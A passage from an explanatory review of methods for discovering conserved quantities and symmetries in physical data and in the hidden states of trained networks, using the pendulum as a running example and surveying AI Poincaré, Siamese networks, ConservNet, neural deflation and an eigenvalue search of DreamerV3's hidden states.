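# Finding invariants, symmetries and conserved quantities in trained neural networks

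## What it means for something to stay constant in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations for a given input is the network's representation of that input, also called its hidden or latent state. Anyone with access to the network can record all of these numbers, but they have no labels explaining what they represent. For example, a network that predicts how a pendulum swings may encode the pendulum's energy in its hidden state, spread across hundreds of activations.

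An invariant is a quantity that keeps its value under a specified change, such as the passage of time or a rotation of the input. Researchers first used programs to search for invariants in measurements of physical systems, and they now also use them on the internals of trained networks.

Searching a trained network for invariants is attractive because the searcher need not know the answer beforehand. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, a review by Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), distinguishes verifying that an algorithm has learned a suspected concept, which is usually easy, from discovering one that nobody had in mind. It cites a conserved quantity in atmospheric chemistry that a program found and specialists later confirmed and generalised. Good predictions are a poor substitute for this kind of inspection. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026)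 trained a diffusion model, which generates output by removing noise step by step, on simulated pendulum motion. Its mean squared error was only 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, yet the energy along its trajectories fluctuated 36,000 times as much as in the true motion.

### The pendulum

A frictionless pendulum with a unit weight on a rigid rod of unit length can swing back and forth or turn over the top. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the downward vertical and the angular velocity ω. The angle changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate −g sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity. Over time, the state traces a curve, called a trajectory, in the plane of θ and ω.

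The pendulum's energy is E = ½ω² − g cos θ, the sum of a kinetic and a potential term. Its derivative along the motion is dE/dt = ω(−g sin θ) + (g sin θ)ω = 0, so energy is a conserved quantity. It is constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories, since a harder initial push gives a larger value. The states with the same E form a level set. At low energy, this is a closed loop around the hanging position, and the pendulum's state keeps moving around it.

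The same test works for any system whose state z moves with velocity f(z). *AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) states it as ∇H · f = 0. The gradient ∇H points in the direction in which H rises fastest, so the condition means that the state always moves at right angles to that direction, or not at all, and H stays constant.

Friction can prevent a system from having a useful conserved quantity. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) explains that when every trajectory settles to the same resting point, a continuous function that stays constant along each trajectory must have the resting point's value everywhere, so it cannot distinguish the trajectories. For a damped spring, Liu and colleagues construct a function that distinguishes the spiralling trajectories but is undefined at the resting point. It divides the logarithm of the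 distance from the resting point by the damping, then adds the angle around that point. At moderate damping, their neural network could not learn this function.

Bao's network was a copy of DreamerV3, a world model (a network trained to predict how an environment evolves). Its only input was 64×64-pixel video of a pendulum, without θ or ω. A single frame shows the angle but not the velocity, so the model had to infer the velocity from the sequence. After each frame the network has a hidden state h, and over a video h traces a trajectory through a high-dimensional space. A conserved quantity of the network is a function C(h) that stays constant along each such trajectory but differs between trajectories.

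C need not be the physical energy. *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (2026) points out that a model which predicts in learned coordinates may preserve a quantity, but that this is evidence about the physics only if that quantity matches the energy computed from the decoded position and momentum.

### Symmetries, generators and Noether's theorem

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a stated function, law or distribution unchanged. For example, swapping left and right changes θ to −θ and ω to −ω but leaves the pendulum's energy the same. This reflection cannot be applied partway, whereas rotations form a continuous family because one can turn by any angle, however small. A continuous symmetry has a generator, which is its infinitesimal version. For rotations of a plane, the generator is the matrix J with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It sends the point (x, y) to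 (−y, x), the direction in which that point starts to move as the rotation begins. Repeating the infinitesimal step produces the full rotation, so turning by an angle a is given by the matrix exponential I + aJ + a²J²/2 + ….

Generators make the search for symmetries practical, because a rotation group has infinitely many members and no program can try them all. Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023) show in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* that the generators that leave a given function unchanged are the solutions to a set of linear equations, so a program can find them with ordinary linear algebra.

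A theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918 links symmetries to conserved quantities. If a system's dynamics come from an action, then every continuous symmetry of that action yields a conserved quantity. The action of a path is the integral over time of a function called the Lagrangian, which in simple mechanics is kinetic minus potential energy. The system follows a path for which small changes leave the action unchanged to first order.

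The pendulum's Lagrangian is ½ω² + g cos θ. It does not depend explicitly on time, so shifting the experiment to a later hour is a symmetry, and the matching conserved quantity is the energy. Without gravity, the Lagrangian does not depend on θ either, so turning the apparatus through any angle is also a symmetry, and ω stays constant instead of rising and falling during every swing as it does with gravity.

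The condition about the action is easy to forget. *On Symmetry and Conserved Quantities in Classical Mechanics* (Butterfield, 2005) distinguishes a symmetry of the Lagrangian from a symmetry of the equations of motion, which only carries solutions to other solutions. For a weight on springs that moves in two dimensions, doubling one coordinate and halving the other gives another valid motion but changes the usual Lagrangian. Many equations with symmetries do not come from any Lagrangian. A pendulum with friction obeys the same law at all times but still loses energy, because a Lagrangian of kinetic minus potential energy cannot represent friction.

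*Dynamical symmetries in the fluctuation-driven regime* (2025) notes that the theorem's converse, that a conserved quantity implies a symmetry, also holds if both terms are defined carefully. Both directions require an action. A trained network's update rule is whatever function training produced, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect that function to derive from an action. Finding a symmetry in a network therefore doesn't establish that there is a conserved quantity, which has to be checked separately.

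### Four things that can be constant

Claims that something "stays constant" in a network can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

The pendulum's energy is a function of its state that stays constant over time. To test whether a function is conserved, one compares how much it varies within each trajectory with how much it varies between trajectories.

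An output can also stay constant when the input changes, without any reference to time. A network that labels photographs, for example, may give the same answer when someone rotates the photograph. Otto and colleagues use a broader definition that also allows the output to change in a matching way. Given the mirrored state of the pendulum, a network that predicts its next state should return the mirrored prediction.

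These two kinds are so closely related that the same network design can learn either a quantity that is constant across observers or one that is constant over time, depending on which observations are paired in training. *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) describes a pair of identical networks trained to predict whether two observations belong together, with each network forced to reduce its observation to a single number. When the matching pairs were one event seen by two observers in relative motion, that number came to track the spacetime interval, −t² + x² + y² + z², on which all observers agree. It tracked the angular momentum when the matching pairs were one orbiting particle at two different times.

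A third possibility is that certain combinations of the weights keep their starting values while the weights themselves change during training. This can happen under gradient flow, an idealisation in which the weights move continuously down the slope of the training error. It is a property of how the network learns and doesn't depend on what the data show.

Finally, a feature can be constant across networks. Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, but both networks may still encode the same quantity. Bao searched three independently trained pendulum models for their best conserved quantity, and its correlation with the true energy was 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975. In six networks with random, untrained weights, the same search gave correlations from 0.170 to 0.908. Three models is a small sample, but their correlations varied far less than those of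 the untrained networks. This agreement shows that training reliably leads to the quantity. A quantity can also recur across networks without being conserved. All three models presumably encode the pendulum's angle, for example, which changes as the pendulum swings.

### Why constancy alone does not pick out the energy

If a search requires only that a function stay constant, a function that returns 7 for every state satisfies it perfectly. Schmidt and Lipson (2009) searched for formulas in motion-tracking data. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, they point out that there are infinitely many trivial invariants, such as sin²(x) + cos²(x), which always equals 1, and infinitely many near misses, such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), which never varies by more than 0.01. A program that rewards small variation will readily return one of these.

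So a search must also require that the quantity differ between trajectories. Bao divides the average variance within trajectories by the total variance. For a constant function, both variances are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Bukowski and colleagues penalize the learned quantity during training if it varies too little between starting states.

Neither remedy helps with relabelling. If E stays constant, so does any function of it, because the rate of change of G(E) is G′(E) · dE/dt, and the second factor is zero. A test of conservation therefore can't distinguish E from E² or exp(E). The exponential has the same level sets as E, only with different values, so one can recover E from it. Squaring loses information here because the pendulum's energy can be negative (it is −g when the pendulum hangs at rest) or positive, so E² has the same value for a swing with E = −2 and a wider one with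 E = 2.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by counting only independent functions, meaning that none can be built from the others, even nonlinearly. E, E² and exp(E) therefore count as one conserved quantity. By this count, a frictionless pendulum has one conserved quantity, and a planet moving in a plane around the sun has three: its energy, its angular momentum and the direction in which its orbit points. When a system has several conserved quantities, a search can also return a combination of them, such as energy plus angular momentum, because that is also constant.

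Bukowski and colleagues trained a network to output a number that stays constant along each pendulum trajectory and varies between trajectories, with no other guidance. The squared correlation between that number and the true energy was about 0.0006. It rose to 0.997 when they added a mild penalty for disagreeing with the true energy at the start of each trajectory. They conclude that conservation alone does not determine which quantity the network learns. Relabelling the energy may explain only part of the low correlation, since a quantity like exp(E) rises with E and would still correlate with it noticeably. The trajectories also lasted only one second, about half a swing, and a slowly drifting function can look constant for that long.

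A search therefore needs a criterion besides conservation to select E over exp(E). The criterion might be a preference for short formulas, agreement with a few known energy values, or the relation between energy and motion in mechanics.

### Encoded, used and causal

If a search returns a quantity that matches the energy, the next question is whether the network uses it. The older tool for such questions is the probe, a simple model, often just a weighted sum, fitted to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't necessarily show that the network learned anything. Random weights can mix the angle and velocity without losing the information in them, so a flexible enough probe can recover the energy from an untrained network.

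An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a quantity that it encodes, such as a pendulum's energy. The experimenter runs the network on a low-energy pendulum and on a high-energy one, then repeats the first run with the part of the activations that encodes energy replaced by the same part from the second. If the network uses the energy, its output should shift towards what a high-energy pendulum would do. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) reports this test on a network that predicts a pendulum's next state from its present one. A probe read the energy almost perfectly, but the swap left the prediction essentially unchanged, so the network encoded the energy without using it for that task.

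A causal variable is one whose value, when set from outside, changes others in a definite way. For a network that predicts a physical system, one can look for such variables in the system or in the network. In a pendulum, angular velocity is a causal variable because pushing the weight changes its later positions according to the law of motion. Energy is a subtler case. One can raise it by lifting the weight or by pushing it, and the next position depends on which. The highest point of the swing depends only on the energy, because ω is zero there and E = −g cos θ fixes the angle. Energy therefore has a definite effect on the turning point, but none on the next position once the angle and velocity are given. Liao and Cao's network fit this pattern. When they trained a new output to report the turning point from the same activations, the swap did change that output.

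A part of a network's activations is a causal variable in its computation if overwriting that part changes the output. Such a variable may not correspond to one that affects the physical system the network is trained on. For example, a network trained on video of a pendulum could rely on the lighting, which does not affect the pendulum's motion, and could ignore a quantity that does. An experimenter can check which variables matter in both the network and the pendulum, because the pendulum's law of motion is known. Nobody has such a law for most of what a language model reads and writes about. An intervention can still show that some part of the model's activations affects the output, but there is no formula for identifying which variable in the world, if any, that part represents.

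## Learning conserved quantities from trajectories

Most methods for finding conserved quantities train a new network instead of searching inside an existing one. The network takes the state of a system, such as a planet's position and velocity, and returns one number that should stay constant along each trajectory. Every such method needs a way to rule out a network that returns the same number for every state, and a way to find a second quantity that is not just a function of the first.

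### Counting conserved quantities

Conserved quantities can be counted without learning any of them. If a state consists of N numbers, the trajectory runs through an N-dimensional space, and each independent conserved quantity confines it to a level set, which removes one dimension. If the trajectory eventually comes close to every state that the conserved quantities allow, their number is N minus the dimension of the surface the trajectory fills. A swinging pendulum has a two-dimensional state and traces a closed curve, so it has 2 − 1 = 1 conserved quantity. A planet moving in a plane has a four-dimensional state and also traces a closed curve, so it has 4 − 1 = 3.

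The hard part is measuring the dimension of a curved surface from a finite set of points. *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2021) first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. Any direction with almost no variation gives a conserved quantity that is a weighted sum of the state variables, and the method sets that direction aside. It then adds random noise of size L to the states and trains a network to move the noisy points back to their original positions. The network has no information about how far the noise has shifted a point along the surface, so it minimizes its error by moving the point straight back onto the surface. This removes the noise perpendicular to the surface and leaves the noise along it.

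Repeating the two steps from one state scatters points over a small patch of the surface. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most and least, then shows almost no variance in some directions. These directions are perpendicular to the surface, one for each conserved quantity. L has to be larger than the noise already in the data but small enough for the patch to be nearly flat. A value around 0.1 worked for all the systems Liu and Tegmark tried.

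They tested the method on five simulated systems and found the correct number of conserved quantities in each: one for a harmonic oscillator, three for a planet, one for a double pendulum, one for a particle in a magnetic trap, and six for three bodies attracting one another in a plane. After rounding, the count was also correct for all 100 random starting states they tried in each system. A separate regression program found formulas for 10 of the 13 quantities they list.

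The method learns no function, so it cannot return a constant one. But from a single trajectory, it still cannot distinguish a conserved quantity from something that never changes at all. Liu and Tegmark point out that in a greyscale video, a pixel that is always black counts as a conserved quantity.

The number of conserved quantities found also depends on the trajectory. A double pendulum generally conserves only its energy, but when Liu and Tegmark released both arms from about 65°, it followed a periodic orbit and the count was three. At small angles the count was two, because the motion splits into two independent oscillations that each conserve their own energy. The extra conserved quantities are real features of these motions, but a researcher who recorded only the periodic orbit would overestimate how many hold for the double pendulum in general. Liu and Tegmark tested the effect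 of noise only on the three-body problem, and only for the four conserved quantities that are weighted sums of the state variables. The program recovered those when the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.01.

### Training on the direction of motion

AI Poincaré 2.0, the later program by Liu and colleagues, learns the conserved quantities themselves. It trains a network that takes a state z and returns H(z), with the objective ∇H · f = 0, where f is the velocity of the state. Automatic differentiation supplies the gradient. The loss is the squared cosine of the angle between f and ∇H, averaged over many sampled states, so it is zero when the two are at right angles at every sampled state.

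For a harmonic oscillator with unit mass and stiffness, the position x changes at the rate v and the velocity v changes at the rate −x, so f = (v, −x). The quantity H = x² + v², which is twice the energy, has the gradient (2x, 2v). The dot product of this gradient with f is 2xv − 2xv = 0 at every state, so the loss is zero. If H = x instead, the gradient is (1, 0), and the squared cosine of the angle between it and f is v²/(x² + v²), which averages ½ over an orbit.

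Dividing by the length of the gradient rules out the constant solution. Otherwise, the network could reduce the loss by making H flatter, which shrinks every gradient. After the division, multiplying H by a thousandth does not change the loss, and for an exactly constant H the loss is undefined, since it is zero divided by zero.

Liu and colleagues found that retraining from new random weights often produced functions highly correlated with one another. To find further quantities, they therefore train several networks together, as many as the state has dimensions, and add a penalty equal to λ times the average squared cosine between the networks' gradients. The energy E and exp(E) have parallel gradients, so a pair of networks that learned them would incur the full penalty. After training, the program collects the gradients at each sampled state into a matrix and counts how many independent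 directions they span, ignoring any that account for less than 1% of the variance.

If λ is too large, this penalty produces false laws. In the oscillator's two-dimensional state space, only one direction is at right angles to the motion. If two networks both learn the energy, their conservation loss is zero and the penalty is λ. If one of them instead learns a function whose gradient points along the motion, the penalty is zero and the average conservation loss is ½. When λ is above ½, the second arrangement has the lower total loss, even though one of its functions is not conserved. Liu and colleagues observed the switch at about λ = ½ and used λ = 0.02 in their main experiments.

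The program found the expected number of conserved quantities in the main test of each system, including two wave equations, and a search over formulas recovered 16 of 20 in symbolic form. For a weight that oscillates at different frequencies in two directions, the first author expected two conserved quantities, because angular momentum is not conserved, but the program found three. A third does exist when the ratio of the frequencies is a fraction such as 1/2. For an irrational ratio, the third quantity is discontinuous everywhere, and the networks could not learn it. They also could not learn the conserved quantity of a moderately damped spring.

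The program can also count quantities that are only approximately conserved. For three bodies with equal masses, it found the four textbook conserved quantities (energy, angular momentum and two components of momentum), but for masses in the ratio 400:20:1 it found five. Liu and colleagues suggest that two of the five are the components of the heaviest body's momentum, which hardly change, and that the other three come from the middle body, which orbits the heaviest like a planet.

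### Laws that hold only locally

Liu and colleagues obtained the four textbook laws by restricting H to a sum of terms for single bodies and pairs of bodies. When they removed the restriction, the count for equal masses rose to eleven. This number is correct, but it is not specific to the three-body problem. By the flow-box theorem, any smooth system with a d-dimensional state has d − 1 independent conserved quantities in a small enough region around any state that is not an equilibrium. In such a region, a change of coordinates can turn all trajectories into straight lines parallel to one axis, so the other d − 1 coordinates stay constant along each trajectory. Three bodies in a plane have a twelve-dimensional state, so they have eleven such quantities.

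A search on a limited range of states can therefore find a law in any smooth system, even a chaotic one. So Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, repeat the search on increasingly large regions and record how many conserved quantities it still finds. In one example, x and y each grow at a rate equal to their current value, so every trajectory runs straight out from the origin. The ratio y/x is constant along each trajectory, but no continuous function can separate the trajectories once the region includes the origin, where they all meet. They trained networks on square regions centred on the point (2, 0). The loss stayed small on squares that excluded the origin, but a sharp peak appeared at the origin as soon as a square included it. For the harmonic oscillator, the search still found x² + y² (with y as the velocity) after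 the same enlargement.

This test needs states outside the original range, which a fixed set of recordings may not contain. Adriazola and colleagues report that in more complicated systems the loss can also rise gradually over a wide area, so no single place marks where the law fails.

They count the quantities in each region with neural deflation, which finds conserved quantities one at a time. The first network minimises the same squared cosine as in AI Poincaré 2.0. The program then freezes that network and trains a second, dividing the second's conservation loss by a measure of its independence from the first. This measure is the squared length of the part of the second network's unit gradient that is perpendicular to the first's gradient. If the second network has learned E² where the first learned E, that part is zero and the loss becomes infinite. A third network must differ from both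 earlier ones in the same way. *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation* (2023), which introduced the method, ends the search when a new network's loss on fresh states exceeds a set multiple of the first network's loss, and discards that network.

The original version counts a narrower class of conserved quantities than AI Poincaré 2.0. It applies to Hamiltonian systems, whose motion follows from an energy function, and requires the quantities to be "in involution". Two quantities are in involution if each stays constant along the motion produced by using the other as the energy function. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) puts the maximum at one such quantity per degree of freedom. A planet moving in a plane has two degrees of freedom, so the original method can return at most two of its three conserved quantities. Adriazola and colleagues drop the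 involution requirement to recover all d − 1 local conserved quantities.

AI Poincaré 2.0 and neural deflation both need the velocity f at each sampled state, which normally means knowing the equations of motion. When the equations are unknown, Liu and colleagues recommend using the original AI Poincaré. *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (2024) first fits a Hamiltonian model to the trajectories and takes the velocities from that model, so any error in the model carries over into the conservation laws it finds.

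### Comparing recorded states

Contrastive methods use only the knowledge of which states belong to the same trajectory, so they don't need velocities. In the Siamese design of Wetzel and colleagues, the program squares the difference between the two networks' outputs for a pair of states and converts it into a probability that the states come from different trajectories. For the motion of a planet, the training data were 50,000 pairs of states from the same orbit and 50,000 pairs made by shuffling the partners. A constant output fails because it makes the difference zero for every pair, so the program gives every pair the same answer and is right only half the time.

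The trained network classified 97% of new pairs correctly. Its output correlated with the angular momentum but not with the energy, although the energy would also have helped with the task. To find the energy, Wetzel and colleagues simulated new orbits that all had the same angular momentum, so the network could not use it to tell orbits apart. The retrained network reached 99% accuracy, and its output correlated with the energy.

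In principle, one can repeat this until no invariants are left to find. When they did this for observers in relative motion and held fixed the one quantity on which all observers agree, accuracy fell to 57%. They add that a network too weak to learn a remaining invariant would give the same result. The procedure also requires control over the data, since existing recordings may not include enough trajectories with equal angular momentum.

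Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, replace the comparison between trajectories with a comparison between real and disturbed states. Their network, ConservNet, has two terms in its loss. The first is the variance of its output F along a trajectory. For the second, the program adds random noise to the same states, computes the variance of the output again and takes its distance from a fixed number Q:

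Var(F(x)) + |Q − Var(F(x + noise))|

The output should therefore stay constant along the trajectory and change by a set amount off it. An output that is constant everywhere makes the first term zero but leaves the second equal to Q, and Ha and Jeong prove that such an output is not a minimum of the loss.

With only 2,000 data points, ConservNet's output had a correlation above 0.9 with the true conserved quantity in all five simulated systems, whether the points came from two long trajectories or a hundred short ones. The systems included a planet's orbit and the Lotka–Volterra equations, a predator-prey model whose conserved quantity contains logarithms. ConservNet also did better than a Siamese network on noisy data and on data with irrelevant extra variables. The Siamese network was erratic at this data size, with two runs on identical settings giving correlations of 0.998 and 0.154. Wetzel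 and colleagues had trained their Siamese network on fifty times as many pairs, so the comparison mostly applies to small data sets.

ConservNet also finds one quantity per model. Ha and Jeong recovered the planet's energy as Wetzel and colleagues did, by fixing the angular momentum. They report that when the data has no invariant, the network fits its training data but fails badly on new data, so such a failure is a warning that there may be no invariant to find.

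Their most demanding test used measurements of a real double pendulum, with 654 points from one trajectory for training. The output stayed steady on the remaining 1.6 seconds of the recording, and two cross-sections of the learned function looked similar to the ideal energy. This is weaker evidence than the simulations provide, because many functions are constant along one curve in a four-dimensional space but vary elsewhere, and one trajectory is not enough to check that the output differs between trajectories as the energy should.

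### False positives

A search can also return a conservation law where none exists. Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, proposes a pipeline, NGCG, to prevent this. A neural network first learns a quantity that varies little within each trajectory compared with how much its average varies between trajectories. Ray trains the network from ten random starting points and keeps the best result. Several regression methods then generate candidate formulas, each of which has to pass two tests.

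The first test divides a formula's standard deviation along each trajectory by the size of its mean and requires these ratios to average below 0.01. A formula can pass this test without being conserved. If a quantity fluctuates by 1 around zero, adding 1,000 to it gives a relative fluctuation of only 0.001. The second test, which Ray calls the diversity filter, rejects such formulas. It divides the spread of the trajectories' averages by the typical fluctuation within a trajectory. Adding 1,000 does not change this ratio, which must be at least 10 for a formula to pass.

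The Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with no conserved quantity, shows why the filter is needed. Its trajectories all wander over the same region, so their long-run averages are similar. NGCG produced formulas for it with relative fluctuations as low as 0.00046, far below the threshold. Their diversity ratio was about 0.16, meaning they varied about six times as much within a trajectory as between trajectories. NGCG correctly reported no law when the filter was on, but accepted a false one when it was off.

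Ray tested NGCG on nine systems. On the four that the paper lists as having a conservation law, it found one every time, with a false discovery rate (the share of accepted formulas that are false) of zero. On the five listed as having no conservation law, it accepted no formulas. The scores did not change when Ray added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. But even by the paper's own count, NGCG needed enough data to avoid false positives. With only 50 training trajectories of the Lotka–Volterra system, the false discovery rate was 0.2, and it fell to zero with 100.

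There are good reasons to doubt the headline figures. First, the list of systems without a conservation law includes some that have one. A frictionless double pendulum conserves energy, and Liu and Tegmark's program found the right number of conserved quantities for it. The restricted three-body problem, in which a light body moves under the gravity of two heavy ones, conserves a quantity called the Jacobi constant. Ray counts finding nothing in these two systems as a success, but it was a miss. Two others on the list are equations for waves and fluids that conserve the spatial average of the field. That average starts at zero in every simulation, so it could not have distinguished one trajectory from another. This leaves the Lorenz system as the only clear test of whether NGCG correctly finds nothing when there is no law.

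Some of the accepted formulas also cannot be exact conservation laws. For two masses joined by springs to each other and to fixed walls, Ray reports a logarithmic function of the sum of the momenta. The walls push on the masses, so this sum changes over time, and no non-constant function of it alone can be conserved. For a single mass on a spring, the stiffness and mass differ between trajectories, but the network receives only the position and momentum. The orbits are ellipses of different shapes that cross, and a function that is constant along each ellipse must have the same value on any two that cross. Ray acknowledges that one formula with fixed coefficients cannot hold across all these trajectories unless it includes the stiffness and mass or does not depend on them. The trigonometric formula that NGCG accepted for this system therefore cannot be an exact law, yet the reported false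 discovery rate is zero.

The result for the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star's motion in a galaxy, is much more convincing. The system's parameters were fixed, and NGCG recovered the exact energy formula, but Ray had chosen a regression method for polynomials because the formula was already known to be a polynomial. The diversity filter is a sensible check that other methods could adopt, but we cannot infer from Ray's rates how often NGCG would be wrong about a system with unknown laws.

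### Building conservation into the model

Some networks conserve a quantity by design. A Hamiltonian neural network, introduced by Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski in 2019, outputs an energy function, and the program computes the motion from that function's derivatives. The learned energy then stays constant along the predicted motion, apart from numerical error, whether or not the real system conserves anything. *Improving Simulations with Symmetry Control Neural Networks* (2021) extends this design by converting the state into coordinates and forcing some of them to have no influence on the energy. The momentum paired with each such coordinate is then constant, and the formulas fitted to these momenta included linear and angular momentum.

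Noether Networks, which Alet and colleagues presented in 2021, learn a quantity together with a predictor. Before each prediction, the program adjusts the predictor so that the quantity changes less over the predicted sequence, and training favors quantities that make the adjusted predictions more accurate. A constant brings no improvement, so training does not favor one. Noether's razor, a 2024 method by van der Ouderaa, van der Wilk and de Haan, makes the conserved quantities part of a Hamiltonian model and selects them by an approximate Bayesian measure that balances fit against complexity. This also discourages trivial constants without a separate penalty. All of these designs can show which constraints help a model predict, but not whether an ordinary network trained without such constraints has come to represent a conserved quantity.

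## Searching the hidden states of a frozen world model

An ordinary world model learns only to predict what comes next, and its design doesn't single out conserved quantities. To check whether it has learned one anyway, a researcher can freeze the model (leave its weights unchanged), run it on recorded videos and search the resulting hidden states. This is harder than searching positions and velocities because a hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, most of them redundant.

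### Counting the variables behind a hidden state

One can start by counting the independent variables on which the hidden states depend. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) counts them for videos of nine physical systems. Its network compresses two consecutive frames into a latent vector and uses it to predict the next two. The vector contains far fewer than the 49,152 numbers in a single frame, but still far more than are necessary to describe a pendulum, whose angle and angular velocity determine everything the video will show.

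Pendulum states differ only in these two variables, so the latent vectors lie near a two-dimensional surface, however many numbers each vector contains. Chen and colleagues measure its dimension from the spacing of the data points. If points lie along a curve, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. The Levina–Bickel algorithm infers d from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours, then averages over all points. AI Poincaré applied a similar idea to a single trajectory, which conserved quantities confine to a lower-dimensional surface. Chen and colleagues use points from many trajectories, so they get the full number of state variables.

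For a single pendulum, Chen and colleagues estimated 2.05, close to the true value of 2. Their estimates for the harder systems were 4.71 for a double pendulum (true value 4), 4.89 for a "swing stick" with two jointed arms (true value 4) and 5.34 for a double pendulum with a spring in place of one arm (true value 6). They rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, and this gave the right answer every time. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have wrongly given 5 for all three harder systems. In *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems*, Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues object that this choice of rounding invites confirmation bias.

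The counts also changed when one of the original researchers repeated the work. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, Zhang and Lipson (2024) reran the method on the same videos and compared it with their own version, which penalises abrupt changes in the latent variables. The table includes three systems whose true number of variables is unknown: a fabric figure moved by a fan, a lava lamp and a fire. The original counts for these three come from a Columbia Engineering press release (2022).

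| System | True number | Chen and colleagues | Rerun by Zhang and Lipson | Their smoother version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

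In the rerun, the answer for the elastic pendulum is wrong even when rounded to the nearest even number. For the fire, the count fell by more than half. The smoother version is much more accurate on the known systems, but all of these figures are hard to trust for a system whose equations are unknown.

To obtain the variables themselves, Chen and colleagues train a second network to compress the latent vector into as many numbers as the rounded count and then reconstruct it. They call these numbers neural state variables. For the single pendulum, a small network could recover the angle from the two neural state variables with an error of about 6°, compared with 20° from the two main directions of variation in a latent vector of 8,192 numbers. The variables therefore contain the right information, but in an arbitrary form. According to Columbia Engineering, two of the four variables for the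 double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms, the other two matched nothing the team tried, and restarting the program produced a different set. Kramer, in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, adds that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to interpret them.

Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, found that neural state variables also often change abruptly between consecutive frames, so they have no usable velocity and the condition ∇H · f = 0 cannot be applied to them. They added a penalty for these jumps and trained another network to output the velocity at each state. Using that network, they estimated the frequency of small pendulum swings as 5.16, against a true value of 5.43. But a conserved quantity found this way is a property of the added network, which may differ from the one under study.

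### Finding an invariant with linear algebra

Bao searches DreamerV3's own hidden states instead of using an extra network. The model was trained on 204 pendulum videos of 120 frames each, with no force applied to the pendulum, and Bao kept another 52 videos for the analysis. Bao runs the frozen model on these 52 videos and records the hidden state h after every frame.

Principal component analysis then reduces h to the 12 directions in which it varies most, giving a vector z of 12 numbers. The system has only two state variables, but a curved two-dimensional surface can extend in many directions, just as the surface of a ball extends in three. With six directions, the recovered quantity had a correlation of 0.721 with the energy, and with eight it reached 0.967. Bao chose 12 using three development models, before analysing the three reported ones.

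The candidates are polynomials in z. There are 1,819 ways to multiply together up to four of the 12 numbers, allowing repeats and leaving out the constant. A candidate C(z) is a weighted sum of these products, and the search has to find the weights, which form a vector a. Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton (2018), in *Discovering conservation laws from data for control*, had already searched a library of functions in this way. They computed how fast each function changes along the motion and used linear algebra to find the weighted sums whose rate of change is zero. Bao instead looks for sums with a low value of the variance ratio introduced earlier:

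ratio(C) = (mean variance within a trajectory) / (total variance) = aᵀWa / aᵀTa

Here W is the covariance matrix of the 1,819 products within a trajectory, averaged over trajectories, and T is their covariance matrix over all the data. The ratio is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity and 1 for one whose average is the same on every trajectory. Its smallest value and the weights that achieve it come from the generalized eigenvalue problem

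Wa = λTa

where each eigenvalue λ is the ratio for its eigenvector a. A single computation therefore ranks a whole set of candidates from most to least conserved, without any training.

The calculation can be done by hand for a harmonic oscillator with unit mass and stiffness. Suppose the only features are x² and v², and the data consist of two orbits, one with r² = x² + v² = 1 and the other with r² = 2. On each orbit x = r cos t and v = −r sin t, so x² = r²(1 + cos 2t)/2 and v² = r²(1 − cos 2t)/2. Both features have variance r⁴/8, and their covariance is −r⁴/8 because one falls by as much as the other rises. The average of r⁴ over the two orbits is (1 + 4)/2 = 5/2, so W has the rows (5, −5)/16 and (−5, 5)/16.

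The total covariance also includes the difference between the orbits. Both features average 1/2 on the smaller orbit and 1 on the larger, which adds a variance of 1/16 to every entry. T therefore has the rows (6, −4)/16 and (−4, 6)/16. Three candidates show what the ratio measures:

- For x² + v², a = (1, 1) and Wa = (0, 0), so λ = 0. This is twice the energy, and it is perfectly conserved.
- For x² − v², a = (1, −1), and Wa and Ta both equal (10, −10)/16, so λ = 1. This quantity averages zero on both orbits, so its average says nothing about which orbit a state is on.
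- For x² alone, the ratio is 5/6, or about 0.83. It varies a great deal within each orbit but has a higher average on the larger one. It is not an eigenvector, so the computation would not return it.

### Separating the energy from its square

The ratio cannot settle which function of the energy the search should return, since all of them are conserved. Bao therefore adds a second criterion, flow alignment, which uses the model's own update. From each recorded state, the model predicts one step ahead without seeing the next frame. The resulting displacement, expressed in the 12 directions, is F(z), and the criterion asks for

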